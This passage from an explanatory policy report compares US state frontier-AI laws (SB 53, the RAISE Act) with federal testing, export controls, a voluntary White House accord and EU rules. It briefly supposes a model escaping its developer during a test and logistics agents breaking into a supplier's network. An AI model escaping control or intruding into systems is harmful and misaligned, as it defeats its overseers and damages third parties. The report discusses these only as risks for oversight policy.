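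In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of that, or 94 percent, is additional tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends mostly on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. If state laws slowed adoption only half as much as Wagener assumed, and tax revenue changed in proportion, the total would fall to roughly $320 billion.

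The $600 billion estimate covers state AI laws in general, so even if it were right, it would be weak evidence about SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Neither act imposes duties on a bank or hospital that wants to use a frontier model, so displacing the acts seems unlikely to speed up adoption much. A full comparison would also have to count the harm that state laws prevent, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

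### A starting point for Congress

Alan Butler of EPIC, the privacy group, agreed at the same panel that a federal law could provide consistency. He proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would give companies one main standard, as Schruers wants, but a demanding one. So the two men disagree mainly about how strict a uniform rule should be and whether states could still exceed it.

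Some support for the state approach comes from a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) rejects SB 53 as the national standard. The two positions are compatible, since a state law can be a good starting point without being strong enough to serve as the national standard.

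CSIS recommends that Congress build on the duties that most states and the European Union already share: a safety framework, publication, risk assessment and mitigation. It concedes that these are the minimum all sides could accept and does not consider them enough in the long run. It also recommends letting officials designate a dangerous model directly, even if it falls below a fixed threshold.

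Congress could also replace state laws with a federal law that leaves the public worse off. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) judged the June draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would displace so much state law. None of the three panelists was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

### What states cannot do

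At the panel, Fiefia proposed that the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over matters such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. His own bill covers catastrophic risk, so it makes most sense as a substitute for federal law until Congress acts. The National Governors Association took a similar view in principles it published on 22 November. According to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026), the association wants the federal government to lead on national security and international cooperation but is wary of federal interference with state laws.

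The table separates legal duties and powers from arrangements that depend on a company's consent.

| Function | What states do | What federal bodies do by law | What rests on promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California requires frameworks and transparency reports; New York and Illinois will follow | The FTC can act against deceptive claims, but no statute requires a safety framework | Companies' voluntary safety policies |
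| Incident reporting | State offices receive confidential reports on a narrow list of events | No general duty for frontier developers | Companies' notices to victims, officials and the public |
| Testing with classified knowledge | Nothing | Federal experts hold the knowledge, but no statute makes developers submit models | Testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
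| Control of military use | Nothing | The president commands the armed forces; Congress funds and regulates them | Limits in companies' own usage policies |
| Export controls | Nothing | The Commerce Department can restrict exports and foreign access | Companies' own limits on where they offer models |
| International agreements | States cannot make treaties | The president negotiates treaties, and the Senate must approve them | The Seoul commitments, which 20 AI companies signed in 2024 |
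| Power to stop a release | No state safety agency can do so; a court might under general law | No safety statute; Commerce can use export controls | Companies' decisions to withhold a model |

#### Federal testing

To judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers may need to compare its answers with secrets that only the federal government holds. A state cannot give its employees access to those secrets. New York's new research centre can test for dangers that scientists understand from public information, but it cannot replace federal testers when a test requires secret information. Lehane makes the same argument for keeping national security reviews away from the states. OpenAI benefits from having fewer regulators, but he is right that states cannot provide this access.

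The federal testing body is CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute. According to CSIS, it has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to examine their models before release. These agreements are voluntary, and Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time* describes the ones CAISI began signing in spring 2026 as covering unclassified evaluations of national security risks. They therefore do not by themselves ensure that testers use the government's classified information.

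The White House considered requiring some form of review. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software flaws on its own, to a small group of vetted organisations. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then spoke of an order that would let developers release future models only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump issued in June created only a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their models.

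Compulsory testing would also need better tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a security think tank, objected to one proposal for a federal framework because experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. The proposal left CAISI to develop the methods later with the companies it would measure. The institute also warned that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the country still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

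#### The White House accord and the FTC's inquiry

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These terms go beyond SB 53, which requires no auditor, but the accord is voluntary, and nobody can sue a company simply for breaking it. *United States*, Tam's guide for companies, contrasts such voluntary federal safeguards with the concrete duties in state law.

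The accord could still have some legal effect. A company that advertises its compliance and then ignores the accord may be deceiving the public, which the FTC and state attorneys general can act against. California is suing OpenAI over its public assurances about safety on a similar theory.

On 30 September an official confirmed that the FTC had opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC can demand documents from companies anywhere in the country, so it can obtain information that developers do not have to give California. But an inquiry may end without a case, and Congress has not told the FTC to judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

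#### Stopping a release

CSIS writes that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to withhold Mythos, and that a different company might have released it. No safety law gave anyone that power, but CSIS also reports that on 12 June the federal government used export controls to block access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, for people who were not US citizens. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes the effect as forcing Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. Checking every user's citizenship is difficult, so blocking foreigners can come close to a general ban.

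Ramzanali and Lenhart add that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release as well, and that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The federal executive therefore has more power over frontier models than its deregulatory policy suggests. It used that power without a public standard for when a model is too dangerous or when a company has done enough. Legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary regulation. Export controls are also a poor tool against a danger inside an American laboratory, such as a model that escapes its developer during a test.

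State officials work under public statutes with fixed deadlines, but they cannot order a developer to hold back a dangerous model unless a court agrees or California's legislature adopts Newsom's proposals.

### Developers outside the laws' reach

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act exempts foreign companies, but a foreign developer can fall outside them in practice. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million on R1, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Its compute would be far below the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. Even if a later Chinese model crossed that threshold, California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the United States. If the company had published the model's weights, Americans could keep running their copies whatever a court ordered.

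Michigan lawmakers have proposed a different threshold, which CSIS thinks they designed with DeepSeek in mind. H.B. 4668 would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent over $100 million on compute for its models in the previous 12 months. New York dropped similar cost tests from the RAISE Act, and CSIS warns that Michigan may do the same.

American laboratories below the revenue threshold are also exempt from the heaviest duties. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has little revenue could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a framework.

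The laws also place duties on developers, not on the companies that use their models. Suppose a logistics company runs agents built on another company's frontier model, and the agents break into a supplier's network. The logistics company does not have to tell OES, but the model's developer might have to, if it found out and the break-in met the definition of an incident.

European law covers some of these cases. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and lets officials designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. CSIS counted about 15 models between the two thresholds in May 2026. Some of the public oversight of American developers therefore comes from the EU, where Americans have no vote. The European rules protect Americans only where a company applies the same safeguards in the United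 States.

### Public oversight without a federal regulator

State law keeps the largest American developers under some binding public oversight. They must publish their safety rules and follow them, and a state can penalise them if they do not. A president cannot cancel those duties by revoking an executive order, which is how Trump ended Biden's reporting rules in January 2025.

Existing state and federal powers do not guarantee that a public authority will examine each frontier model before release, or be able to stop one that proves too dangerous. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, finds in an internal test that an unreleased model gives expert help with a biological weapon. Alder must send OES a summary of that assessment, which might arrive up to three months later. OES has no classified information with which to check the result, and no power to forbid the release. CAISI might be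 able to check it, but only if Alder agreed to a test. The Commerce Department might be able to restrict foreigners' access to the model if it learned of the danger and decided to act. SB 53 does not require OES to tell CAISI or the Commerce Department.
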